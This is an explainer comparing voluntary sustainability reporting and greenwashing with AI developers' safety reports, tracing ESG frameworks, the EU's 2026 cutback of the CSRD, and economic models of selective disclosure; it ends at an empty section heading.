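# Voluntary sustainability reporting and greenwashing as a precedent for AI safety reports

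## What are sustainability reports and AI safety reports, and why compare them?

A sustainability report is a company's published account of its environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, including its greenhouse gas emissions, its treatment of workers and communities, and its board's oversight of both. An AI safety report is any document in which an AI developer publishes evidence about a model's dangers and safeguards. Companies began issuing sustainability reports under voluntary frameworks. Researchers then found that companies played up good news and left out bad news in many of these reports. Some governments made reporting compulsory, and in 2026 the European Union cut back its own mandate. AI safety reports are much newer and also began voluntarily. If they develop in the same way, the history of sustainability reporting can help predict what will happen to them.

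### What the two documents contain

By 2021, more than nine in ten companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, were publishing sustainability reports. Mardi Witzel and Niraj Bhargava cite this figure in *AI-Related Risk* (2023), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They add that the quality of the data varies considerably.

A sustainability report usually appears once a year. The company's own staff write it, often with consultants, mainly for investors, though customers, employees, regulators and campaigners read it too. It mixes figures with narrative. Under the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) template for software firms, for example, a company reports the number of its data breaches, the number of law-enforcement requests it received for user data, the number of users concerned and the percentage of requests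 that led to disclosure. It also describes its privacy policies and its approach to security risks in prose, which gives it far more freedom in what to say. Other frameworks, such as those of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) and the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), cover different topics, and a company with no legal duty to report can choose among them. Even when two companies report the same item, they may measure it differently. King's College London relays a finding by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that AI companies use different methods to calculate the environmental impact of their systems.

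The nearest equivalent among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, is the system card, which some call a model card. A developer issues this safety report with a particular model, so its timing depends on product launches rather than the calendar. Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and another for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

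Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is a typical AI safety report. Anthropic wrote it and ran most of the tests. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, the model's ability to speed up AI research, its behaviour as an agent on a computer, child safety, mental health and political even-handedness. Some of the results are judgements. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as "low". Other results compare the model with earlier ones, and several of these are unfavourable. Opus 5.5 did worse than Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. In agent tests without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, it refused a smaller share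 of malicious requests than any other model Anthropic compared.

The weapons judgement is based on a safety framework, a developer's published rules for which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework is roughly equivalent to a climate pledge, and the system card to a progress report on that pledge. The comparison is useful because it separates keeping a pledge from reporting on it well, and a company can report honestly on a pledge it is breaking or report badly on one it is keeping.

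### The vocabulary of misleading reports

Selective disclosure means publishing favourable facts while withholding unfavourable ones of the same kind. For example, a manufacturer with ten plants discloses selectively if it reports emissions only for the seven plants where they fell, even if all seven figures are accurate. Greenwashing is the broader practice of making environmental performance look better than the facts support, whether through selective disclosure, vague claims or false ones.

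The AI industry has itself been accused of greenwashing. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, collected prominent claims that AI will help to cut emissions and checked the evidence offered for each. Only 26 percent cited published academic research, and 36 percent cited nothing. Most of the claims concerned older, narrow kinds of machine learning, while the growth in data centres comes largely from chatbots and image generators, so a true statement about one technology ended up as an excuse for the energy use of another. *Big Tech's claims that AI can help fix the climate crisis are* (2026), a Guardian story republished in Mother Jones, puts the sample at 154 statements and traces one of them to its source. Google had repeated an estimate that AI could mitigate 5 to 10 percent of global emissions by 2030. The estimate came from a report that Google commissioned from the consultancy BCG.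 BCG had taken it from its own 2021 blog post, which gave the basis as "experience with clients". Campaign groups paid for Joshi's analysis, and a claim without a citation may still be true, but these caveats do less to excuse the weak sourcing of the BCG estimate.

Safetywashing, like greenwashing, means giving a better impression than the facts support, in this case of AI safety. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 July 2022, to make the behaviour easier to notice. His example was a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence", though he added that he had spoken to nobody there and might be missing something. He may not have coined the word. One reader commented on the post that they had often heard it among AI ethics researchers in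 2018, and the reply was that a search before publication had turned up little. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, brought the term into technical research to describe a narrower concern, that a gain in a model's general ability can pass for a gain in safety if the benchmark rewards both.

It is easier to accuse an AI developer of misleading people about safety than to prove it. Critics who accuse a company of greenwashing can often cite its emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI safety has no such unit, and people who disagree about which dangers matter will disagree about which reports mislead. For example, a developer that works on reducing biased or hateful output and a critic who worries about human extinction may sincerely disagree about whether that work is safety work or a distraction.

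Materiality is the test of which facts are important enough that a company must report them. Under financial materiality, a fact counts if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to change an investor's decision. Double materiality also covers the company's effects on people and the environment, whether or not these ever affect its accounts. The choice between them matters a great deal for AI. Witzel and Bhargava, who consider only financial materiality, point to February 2023, when Google's shares lost nine percent, about $100 billion, in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual error. That error was plainly material by the financial test, but a model's ability to help a stranger make a pathogen might not affect the share price until somebody used it.

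Assurance is an outside party's opinion on a report, and it can be limited or reasonable. In limited assurance, the reviewer states that nothing came to its attention to suggest the information is wrong, usually after enquiries and fairly light checks. Reasonable assurance requires more testing and gives a positive opinion that the information is sound, which makes it closer to a financial audit. Readers easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance. System cards sometimes include outside work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reached findings consistent with Anthropic's own on automated AI research. This is a check on one claim about the model rather than an opinion on the whole document.

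### What they have in common

Sustainability reports and AI safety reports are comparable because the companies that write them are in a similar position. The company has the information, readers cannot check what it reports, any harm it causes falls largely on other people, and it gains from making a good impression.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an inherent information deficit between industry and government. Developers know how they trained a model, how it behaved in tests and which safeguards failed, while officials mostly know what developers choose to tell them. Similarly, a factory's managers know more about its emissions than the people living downwind. In both cases most of the damage occurs outside the firm, although a badly misaligned model could also hurt its own developer.

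Both kinds of report are hard for outsiders to check. Verifying an emissions figure requires fuel bills, meter readings and supplier data. Verifying a system card requires the model in the form the developer tested, which is often unavailable outside the company. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on covert influence campaigns, for instance, it used a variant with reduced safety training. Most people never read the card anyway. When Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) repeated the company's statement that extensive safety evaluations had preceded the release, and many readers will have had no other information about the model's safety.

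A developer benefits from a reputation for safety among customers, recruits and legislators, and now among shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Announcements* page, the roadshow for its share sale, a round of presentations to prospective investors, began on 10 November 2026, one day after the Fable 5.2 release. The company was listed by the end of the month, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). A listed company answers to shareholders, whom companies have always tried to win over with sustainability reports.

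This structure explains why a developer might be tempted to mislead, but it doesn't show that any developer has done so. Drug makers, banks and aircraft manufacturers have the same incentive, since they also know more than the public does and profit from looking safe. Kolt and colleagues take aviation, healthcare and finance as their models, and propose that developers report much of the sensitive material to governments rather than to the public. Aviation regulators, however, can inspect a new aircraft themselves. Sustainability reporting developed without such inspectors, on the theory that publication would do much to hold companies accountable, and in this respect it resembles AI safety reporting more closely than aviation does.

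### Who has drawn the comparison

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), who have spent decades on sustainability reporting, make the comparison most directly in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, which asks what AI companies should borrow from that field. They argue that a developer should start with its audience, because investors allocating capital, governments writing rules and researchers studying safety need different facts, and no single document will serve them all. A benchmark score that helps a researcher, for example, may mean little to a legislator. The developer should then consider materiality, which they define by the decisions of a report's primary users. They observe that companies like to describe the programmes they have in place, but readers would often learn more from where the risks are concentrated and who in management and on the board is responsible for them. Finally,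 they set out five standards of quality: comparability between companies, consistency from year to year, timeliness, clarity and accuracy.

This advice on how to report well comes from authors who think reporting can work. The five standards don't require poor results to appear beside good ones, although the materiality test would rule out an omission large enough to change a reader's decision. The authors also disclose a stake in the matter. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope counts it among his clients.

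Witzel and Bhargava had reached a similar view in 2023, starting from accounting. They saw ESG reporting as slightly further along the same path from statements of principle to metrics and assigned responsibilities, and proposed including AI in the global sustainability standards then being prepared. SASB's template for software firms covered privacy and data security but not whether a model was accurate, fair or explainable, and they wondered whether AI developers needed their own industry category. Both work with NuEnergy.ai, an AI governance firm. Their paper deals mostly with ordinary companies that use AI, and its view of the danger now looks dated. They wrote that nothing about the technology at the time should let it escape human control. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", a change it attributed in its August 2026 Risk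 Report to uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024) follows Witzel and Bhargava's approach and offers a framework and toolkit, mainly for investors, for assessing how responsibly companies handle AI.

Dhanorkar (2026), a scholar of corporate sustainability, is gloomier. His essay, *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge says a lot about how ‘AI washing’ became*, compares greenwashing with "AI washing", the overselling of AI's benefits while glossing over its risks. Fortune reprinted the essay on 21 May; the aggregator QOSHE lists the original in The Conversation three days earlier. The essay opens with a shoe company whose shares rose 600 percent after it announced a vague turn to AI. He says AI lacks four things that sustainability reporting also lacked at first: common standards, a duty to determine and disclose material effects, third-party verification,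 and enforcement. He estimates that sustainability reporting took more than 25 years to get from a first framework to mandatory standards, and says AI may not have that long.

His evidence is only loosely relevant to AI safety reports. It concerns commercial claims, mostly about what AI can do for a business, and exaggerating a product's abilities is a different mistake from understating its dangers. In his examples of enforcement, Volkswagen was penalized for cheating on emissions tests and BP for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, not for anything in a sustainability report. He also says the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) covers more than 50,000 companies, but that figure predates the 2026 cutback. His remark that accountability rules need durable political support has held up better.

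### What "the same path" would have to mean

None of these authors tries to show that AI safety reports have already developed the way sustainability reports did. That stronger claim has four parts, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. The content is selective. A thin or flattering report is not enough to establish this. Somebody has to show that the developer had an unfavourable result of the same kind as the ones it published, and kept it back.
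2. Conduct departs from the claims. The evidence has to come from outside the report: a test that the developer promised and skipped, say, or a threshold that a model crossed without the promised response.
3. Checking is weak. Either no independent party has enough access to find an error, or a company that misleads its readers pays too little for it to matter.
4. Voluntary reporting turns into a legal duty. The sustainability record includes a retreat as well as an advance, so the direction of AI law matters along with the number of statutes. So does the question of real effects, meaning changes in what companies do, as opposed to what they write, that a reporting rule brings about.

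## How did sustainability reporting become law, and why was the law cut back?

Private organisations spent about 20 years working out what a sustainability report should contain before the European Union turned much of their work into binding standards. It then exempted most companies from the new reporting duty before they had published a report under it.

### The voluntary frameworks

In 1997 two Boston non-profits, Ceres and the Tellus Institute, founded the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI). Until then, companies that published environmental reports largely decided for themselves what to include. GRI's guidelines, which appeared in full in 2000, gave them a common list of topics and indicators. GRI wrote for workers, neighbours and campaigners as well as shareholders, so it asked mainly about a company's effects on the world. Reporting was still voluntary, and companies chose which indicators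 to use.

CDP, founded in London in 2000 as the Carbon Disclosure Project, sent a climate questionnaire to the world's largest listed companies on behalf of institutional shareholders, and it named the companies that did not answer. Because every company was asked the same questions, the answers were easier to compare than reports that each company had designed for itself.

The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), founded in 2011, narrowed the contents of a report to what investors in a particular industry would need. In 2018 it published 77 industry standards, including the software template described earlier. Two banks would report on the same things, which would be quite different from what a mining company would report.

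Financial regulators became involved in 2015, when the Financial Stability Board, a body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) because it feared that investors were mispricing climate risk. In June 2017 the task force recommended 11 disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. It also asked companies to describe how their strategies would hold up under different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less. Governments could adopt these recommendations more easily than ones written by campaigners, and Britain and New Zealand soon based reporting rules on them.

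By then companies were complaining about the number of frameworks. In 2021 the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards that most countries use, created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) to bring the frameworks together. The foundation absorbed SASB's parent organisation in 2022, and in June 2023 the ISSB issued two standards. S1 covers sustainability risks in general and refers companies to SASB's industry standards, while S2 covers climate and keeps the TCFD's four headings. The TCFD disbanded that October, having completed its work. The ISSB's standards bind companies only where a government or regulator adopts them. They also use only financial materiality, so companies need not report harm to other people, which was GRI's original concern, unless that harm could affect their own prospects.

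### From voluntary texts to European law

The EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD) of 2014 made reporting compulsory for large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. From the 2017 financial year, they had to cover the environment, their workforce, human rights and corruption. They could still use GRI, another framework or none, so the contents of the reports remained largely voluntary. In 2019 the Commission added the TCFD's recommendations to its non-binding guidelines for these reports.

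The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), published in the Official Journal on 16 December 2022, replaced that freedom with a single set of rules. According to a law firm's overview on Mondaq, the main requirements were that a company put its sustainability information in a dedicated section of its management report and apply double materiality. A paper mill, for example, would report pollution that harmed a river even if the pollution cost the mill nothing, and a drought that threatened its production even if the mill did not cause it.

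The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which the Commission adopted in July 2023, set out the detailed requirements. EFRAG, the non-profit association that advises the Commission on reporting standards, wrote the drafts. It worked with GRI on the disclosures about a company's effects on the world and modelled the structure on the TCFD's four headings. The standards contained well over 1,000 data points, each a single figure or statement. No company had to report all of them, because most applied only if the company judged the topic material.

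The CSRD was to take effect in stages. Companies already covered by the NFRD would report first, on the 2024 financial year. Other large companies would follow a year later, and listed small and medium-sized companies would come last. A company counted as large if it met two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover, or more than €25 million in assets. The usual estimate was that the CSRD would cover about 50,000 companies, up from fewer than 12,000 under the NFRD.

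### How the EU cut the law back

Only the first wave of companies reported under the original rules. On 26 February 2025, as those companies were publishing their first CSRD reports, the Commission proposed Omnibus I, a package of amendments to several sustainability laws.

The quickest part to pass was the "stop-the-clock" directive, Directive (EU) 2025/794, which appeared in the Official Journal on 16 April 2025, seven weeks after the proposal. It postponed the reporting duty by two years for every company that had not yet started, so that they would not spend money preparing for rules that were about to change. For the first wave of companies, which had already started, the Commission adopted a separate "quick fix" amendment in July 2025, published in the Official Journal on 10 November. Among other things, it let them wait until the 2027 financial year to estimate the future financial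 effects of certain sustainability risks.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) permanently narrowed the reporting duty. It appeared in the Official Journal on 26 February 2026 and entered into force on 18 March. The duty now applies only to companies with both more than 1,000 employees on average and a net turnover above €450 million. Small and medium-sized listed companies are no longer covered. Many first-wave companies will fall outside the law from the 2027 financial year, and member states may exempt them for 2025 and 2026 as well.

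According to the overview on Mondaq, the cutback reduces the number of companies that must report by about 85 percent. If the original number was 50,000, the usual estimate, about 7,500 would remain, fewer than the NFRD covered. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that the EU now places a much heavier duty on a smaller group of companies than it did in 2017.

Other changes in the directive affect what the remaining reports will contain:

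- The Commission loses its power to adopt binding standards for particular industries, the first of which were due by 30 June 2026. It may offer guidance instead. The EU has therefore given up, for now, the part of its plan that most resembled SASB's work.
- A reporting company may not require a supplier with up to 1,000 employees to provide more than a new voluntary standard asks for. If the supplier's information is missing, the company may use estimates.
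- Companies may leave out trade secrets and, under certain conditions, information that would seriously harm their commercial position. The legislators wanted such cases to remain exceptional, but a company that wishes to hold back an awkward fact now has a lawful reason to try.

The European Commission then shortened the standards themselves. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), adopted on 3 July, builds on a draft in which EFRAG cut the mandatory data points by 61 percent. The reduction is more than 70 percent if voluntary data points are included, according to The Brussels Times. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected before their scrutiny period ended on 4 September, according to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026). The revised standards appeared in the Official Journal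 on 21 September and entered into force on 10 November. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, though companies may use them a year early.

Some of the revisions only remove clutter. For example, the Commission's changes generally require companies to leave out immaterial information, which EFRAG's draft had only allowed them to do. Other revisions give management more discretion. A company may decide what is material from the top down, without assessing each impact separately, and may choose between two ways of setting the boundary for its greenhouse gas emissions. But the Commission kept double materiality, and a company whose climate targets are incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C must disclose this in any transition plan it reports.

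Companies outside the mandate can still report voluntarily, and on the same day in July the Commission adopted a shorter standard for them. European law now gives most of the 50,000 companies a recommended list of contents but no duty to publish, as GRI did when it began.

### Why the EU retreated

The Commission justified cutting back the law by pointing to the cost of reporting. The European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted this argument in the directive's preamble, which cites *The future of European competitiveness*, a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi's report identified the reporting framework as "a major source of regulatory burden". The Parliament and Council added that the largest companies have the greatest effects on society and the environment and can best afford to report on them. They also cited evidence that companies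 required to report were making disproportionate requests for data from small suppliers, many of which had no duty to report themselves.

According to the European Commission, EFRAG estimated that the revised standards would save companies an average of 34 percent of their reporting costs over five years. That amounts to €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031, or about €4.7 billion including savings to suppliers. These figures are based on EFRAG's draft rather than the final text, and on the companies covered by the Commission's original proposal, which had a much lower turnover threshold than the law that followed. EFRAG also judged that readers of the reports would lose little, but it found the benefits to readers hard to quantify and assessed them mainly qualitatively.

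The savings are believable, since a company with less to report should spend less on reporting. It is harder to tell whether the original rules were making European companies uncompetitive, or whether the savings are worth the information lost. An impact assessment before the proposal might have helped answer both questions, but the Commission treated the matter as urgent and skipped the assessment and the ordinary public consultation.

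Eight organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. On 27 November 2025 she found maladministration by the Commission. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* reports that the Commission had not sufficiently justified the urgency to the public or documented why it departed from its own rules. Her finding covered the sustainability proposal and two other fast-tracked proposals, on farming and migrant smuggling. The Commission accepted that it should record and explain exemptions from its rules properly.

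Transparency International EU, the Brussels office of the anti-corruption movement, went further in October 2026 and said Omnibus I shows severe risks of policy capture, in which a narrow set of interests steers public decisions. Its report, *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), focuses on a closed-door roundtable that the Commission held on 6 February 2025 instead of a public consultation. The Commission did not publish the list of participants, and Transparency International obtained it only through a formal request for documents, 17 months after the roundtable.

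Of the 110 organisations on the list, 37.3 percent were business associations, 29.1 percent companies, 11.8 percent non-governmental organisations, 5.5 percent trade unions and 1.8 percent academic institutions, according to ABC Color's *La CE escuchó sobre todo a empresas y EE.UU. al relajar normas* (2026). Excluding EU-wide associations, the participants came from only 12 of the 27 member states, and there were as many organisations linked to the United States as there were from Spain or the Netherlands.

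Kergueno and colleagues also counted the published meetings of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplification, and Jörgen Warborn, who led Parliament's work on the package. Less than 4 percent of the meetings were with organisations representing small and medium-sized businesses, although relief for such businesses was a main justification for the package. ExxonMobil met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable and later claimed that a law in the package had been "modified because of our advocacy".

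The Commission rejects the criticism, according to *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker* (Verstl, 2026). The report makes a strong case that business had far better access than anyone else, but a weaker case that this access caused the cutback. ExxonMobil was talking about the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which is separate from the reporting law and requires companies to look for and deal with harm in their operations and supply chains. The counts of meetings cover every subject that Dombrovskis and Warborn discussed, and an economics commissioner would meet many companies in any case. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had announced the omnibus in November 2024, three months before the roundtable, so the participants can't have given her the idea there, though they may have influenced how deep the cuts went.

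Electoral politics partly explains why the cuts were so deep. The Commission proposed the threshold of 1,000 employees but left the turnover threshold at €50 million, and Parliament and the Council raised it to €450 million in the final law. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* attributes Parliament's negotiating position to a new coalition of conservative and right-wing parties. Most governments also supported the cuts. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) for 24 February record one vote against the directive, from Czechia, and abstentions from Austria, Belgium and Bulgaria. Czechia objected because it wanted to go further and make sustainability reporting voluntary again.

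Companies did face a large new expense, so the cost argument was not necessarily a pretext. But they also had much better access to policymakers than the groups who wanted them to bear that expense. The benefits of reporting were spread across readers who had little say, and nobody had quantified those benefits. A later section considers whether the reports had changed companies' conduct, which might have justified the expense.

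### The United States and the ISSB countries

The United States retreated from its national rule before any company had to comply with it. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose climate risks that were material to investors. Larger companies would also have had to report their own emissions and those from the energy they bought, if material. The SEC had already dropped the most contested part of its 2022 proposal, a requirement to report emissions from suppliers and customers. Even so, states and business groups sued at once, and the SEC suspended the rule within a month. After a change of government, it stopped defending the rule in March 2025. That September the appeals court put the case on hold and left the SEC to decide whether to defend the rule or reconsider it.

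California enacted two climate disclosure laws of its own in October 2023. SB 253 applies to public and private companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. In November 2025, weeks before the first SB 261 reports were due, a federal appeals court blocked enforcement of that law but not of SB 253. The court was considering a claim by business groups that SB 261 violated the First Amendment by compelling them to speak.

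According to *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026), reporting under SB 253 was due to begin in November 2026. The first reports cover a company's own emissions and those from its energy use, and emissions from suppliers and customers are added from 2027. The law also applies to AI developers. As of August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, two of the companies best known for AI safety reports, had disclosed its emissions or published a sustainability report, although ExxonMobil had done so voluntarily for years.

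Elsewhere, governments have mostly moved towards compulsory reporting by adopting the ISSB standards. By mid-2025 the IFRS Foundation counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted the standards, used them in some other way or were completing the steps to do so. Their commitments vary widely. Australia began phasing in compulsory climate reports in January 2025 but left its version of the general standard, S1, voluntary. Japan chose to start with its largest listed companies. Some regulators have slowed down. Canada's regulators paused work on a climate disclosure rule in April 2025, and Singapore's gave smaller listed companies more time that August. Still, the EU's cutback has not led to a general return to voluntary reporting, and the ISSB countries began with a narrower duty that gave companies less to resist.

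### Timeline

For EU laws, the dates are those of publication in the Official Journal unless the entry states otherwise.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Ceres and the Tellus Institute found GRI |
| 2000 | GRI issues its first full guidelines; CDP begins in London |
| 15 November 2014 | EU: Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD) |
| June 2017 | TCFD issues its recommendations |
| November 2018 | SASB issues standards for 77 industries |
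| 16 December 2022 | EU: Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) |
| June 2023 | ISSB issues S1 and S2 |
| October 2023 | TCFD disbands; California's governor signs SB 253 and SB 261 |
| 22 December 2023 | EU: first European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) |
| March–April 2024 | SEC adopts its climate rule, then suspends it |
| 26 February 2025 | European Commission proposes Omnibus I |
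| March 2025 | SEC stops defending its rule |
| 16 April 2025 | EU: "stop-the-clock" directive |
| November 2025 | US appeals court blocks SB 261; European Ombudsman finds maladministration over Omnibus I |
| 26 February 2026 | EU: Directive (EU) 2026/470, in force from 18 March |
| 21 September 2026 | EU: revised ESRS, in force from 10 November |
| November 2026 | Scheduled start of reporting under SB 253 |
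| 1 January 2027 | New EU thresholds and revised ESRS apply to financial years beginning on or after this date |

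## Why would a company publish good news and hold back bad?

The EU has returned most companies to voluntary reporting, so they can again choose which facts to publish. According to a simple economic argument, this freedom should make little difference, because companies with good results will publish them and readers will assume the worst about companies that stay silent.

### The unraveling argument

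Around 1980, economists worked out an argument they call unraveling. Suppose five companies have environmental records that deserve scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Investors can verify any score that a company publishes but can't see one that it withholds. If all five stay silent, investors value each at the average, 6, so the two best companies gain by publishing. Investors then know that the silent companies average 4, so the company with a 6 publishes too. The last two average 3, so the company with a 4 also publishes. Only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing, and investors can work out its score from its silence.

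The argument depends on several conditions, and sustainability reports often break them:

- Readers can check what a company publishes. With sustainability reports, they usually can't.
- Publishing costs nothing. In practice, collecting emissions data from hundreds of suppliers is expensive, and an admission of pollution may help somebody who is suing the company.
- Readers know that the company has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a theoretical paper, describes a seller whose product test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, and buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or no result. In the same way, a company that omits its suppliers' emissions may never have measured them.
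- Readers treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experimental game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players on the other side were too trusting about what they had not seen, unless they got repeated feedback, which readers of an annual report seldom get.
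- Readers want the same things. V. Joseph Hotz and a co-author showed that when buyers care about different features of a product, even a high-quality seller may prefer to withhold information that costs nothing to publish, because better-informed buyers would force competing sellers to cut their prices. Readers of sustainability reports also differ in what they care about, from water use to child labour.
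- Reports are comparable. Christensen, Hail and Leuz, in *Adoption of CSR and Sustainability Reporting Standards*, note that companies' reports vary so much that readers struggle to use and compare them. If every company chooses its own indicators, a missing one doesn't stand out.

### Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash

Because a sustainability report covers many subjects, a company can publish some results and withhold others. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, built what they believed was the first economic model of this choice. They use "greenwash" to mean only selective disclosure, not lying. One of their examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it. Those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

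The model works as follows:

1. A company has two activities. Each has a probability *r* of turning out well for the environment and otherwise turns out badly.
2. The manager has a probability *θ* of learning how each activity turned out, and so may know about both, one or neither.
3. The manager decides which known results to publish. He can withhold a result but can't invent one.
4. If the company publishes one good result and nothing about its other activity, an activist investigates. With some probability, the activist proves that the manager was hiding a bad result and imposes a penalty, for example by organising a boycott. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by that probability.
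5. Investors value the company on the basis of what it published and what they infer from the gaps.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the activist punishes companies for concealment rather than pollution. They based this rule on how campaigners seemed to behave. BP, which advertised its efforts against global warming, was a bigger target than Exxon, which had loudly doubted that climate change was a problem.

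A manager who knows only of good results publishes them, and one who knows only of bad results stays silent. A penalty for greenwash changes neither decision. It matters only when the manager knows of one good result and one bad one, and so can publish both, neither or only the good one.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has one good activity, which adds 10 to its reputation if disclosed, and one bad activity, which subtracts 10 if disclosed. Readers value an undisclosed activity at 1. Disclosing both yields 10 − 10 = 0, and disclosing neither yields 1 + 1 = 2. Disclosing only the good one yields 10 + 1 = 11, minus the expected penalty.

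| What the company discloses | Expected penalty of 5 | Expected penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both activities | 0 | 0 |
| Only the good activity | 6 | 1 |
| Neither activity | 2 | 2 |

With an expected penalty of 5, selective disclosure is still the company's best choice. A penalty of 10 deters it, but the company then prefers staying silent to being candid. Raising the penalty further wouldn't help, because it affects only the middle row of the table.

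This example assumes that readers value an undisclosed activity at 1 no matter what the company does. In Lyon and Maxwell's full model, readers adjust their beliefs based on what the company leaves out. A value of 1 corresponds to a 55 percent chance that an activity turned out well. Suppose the manager also has an even chance of learning each result. Readers know that a manager with only good news would have published it, so they become suspicious of silence. Lyon and Maxwell's formulas then give silence a value of about −4.8, below the 0 that the company gets for full disclosure. Readers also discount good news published alone, to about 7.6 before the penalty.

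With an expected penalty of 5, selective disclosure is still the company's best option, at 2.6. With a penalty of 10, the company discloses both results about 78 percent of the time and only the good one otherwise. If it always disclosed both, readers would come to expect that and take good news at face value again, and the company would then gain by hiding the bad result. Once the expected penalty exceeds 11, the company doesn't gain by hiding the bad result even when readers take good news at face value, so it always discloses both. In the simple example, a harsh penalty led the same company to publish nothing, but it discloses both results here because readers are suspicious enough of missing ones.

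Even when the penalty is high enough to rule out selective disclosure, a company with mixed results stays silent rather than disclosing everything if *r* is greater than 1/(2 − *θ*). If the manager has an even chance of learning each result (*θ* = 0.5), that threshold is two-thirds. For example, when 80 percent of a company's activities turn out well (*r* = 0.8), readers mostly assume that its silence means it has no results yet. Silence is then worth about 5.5 to the company, while full disclosure is still worth 0. Lyon and Maxwell call companies above the threshold "uninformed greens". Companies below it, the "informed browns", disclose everything when the penalty is harsh, because a success improves their poor reputation and readers expected the failure anyway.

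With no penalty for selective disclosure, every company with mixed results publishes the good ones and withholds the bad. A modest penalty stops companies with very good or very bad reputations from doing this, but those in between continue because they have a lot to gain from reporting a success and a lot to lose from admitting a failure.

Silence also becomes harder to excuse as *θ* rises. If readers are sure the manager knows both results, they treat any gap as a hidden failure, and the company discloses everything, as in the unraveling argument. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for public policies that encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which measure a company's effects on the environment. In their model, a company has no reason to adopt one voluntarily, because it could then no longer plead ignorance.

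The model takes environmental performance as given, so it can't show whether a penalty would make a company pollute less. It also assumes the activist follows a fixed rule, whereas real campaigners choose their targets for their own reasons.

### Do better or worse performers disclose more?

Signalling theory predicts that better performers disclose more. A company with low emissions wants investors to distinguish it from its rivals, and a rival with high emissions can't honestly publish the same figure. Legitimacy theory predicts the opposite. A company needs public acceptance to keep operating, and one with a poor record is more likely to lose it, so it discloses more to defend itself. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, other large oil companies devoted more of their annual reports to the environment, which fits legitimacy theory.

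Field studies have supported both theories, and Lyon and Maxwell's model may explain why. A better performer is more likely to have purely good results, which it will publish. But if its results are mixed and activists are watching, it is more likely than a worse performer to say nothing. The number of disclosures can therefore rise or fall as performance improves, depending on how much pressure companies face and how much they know about their own performance.

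Neither theory implies that a company will publish only flattering facts. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) cites research in which companies disclosed negative environmental information as well as positive. It also cites evidence that greenwashing can backfire if the audience thinks it is untruthful. A company defending its legitimacy may therefore admit a problem that everybody already knows about.

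### Other causes of greenwashing

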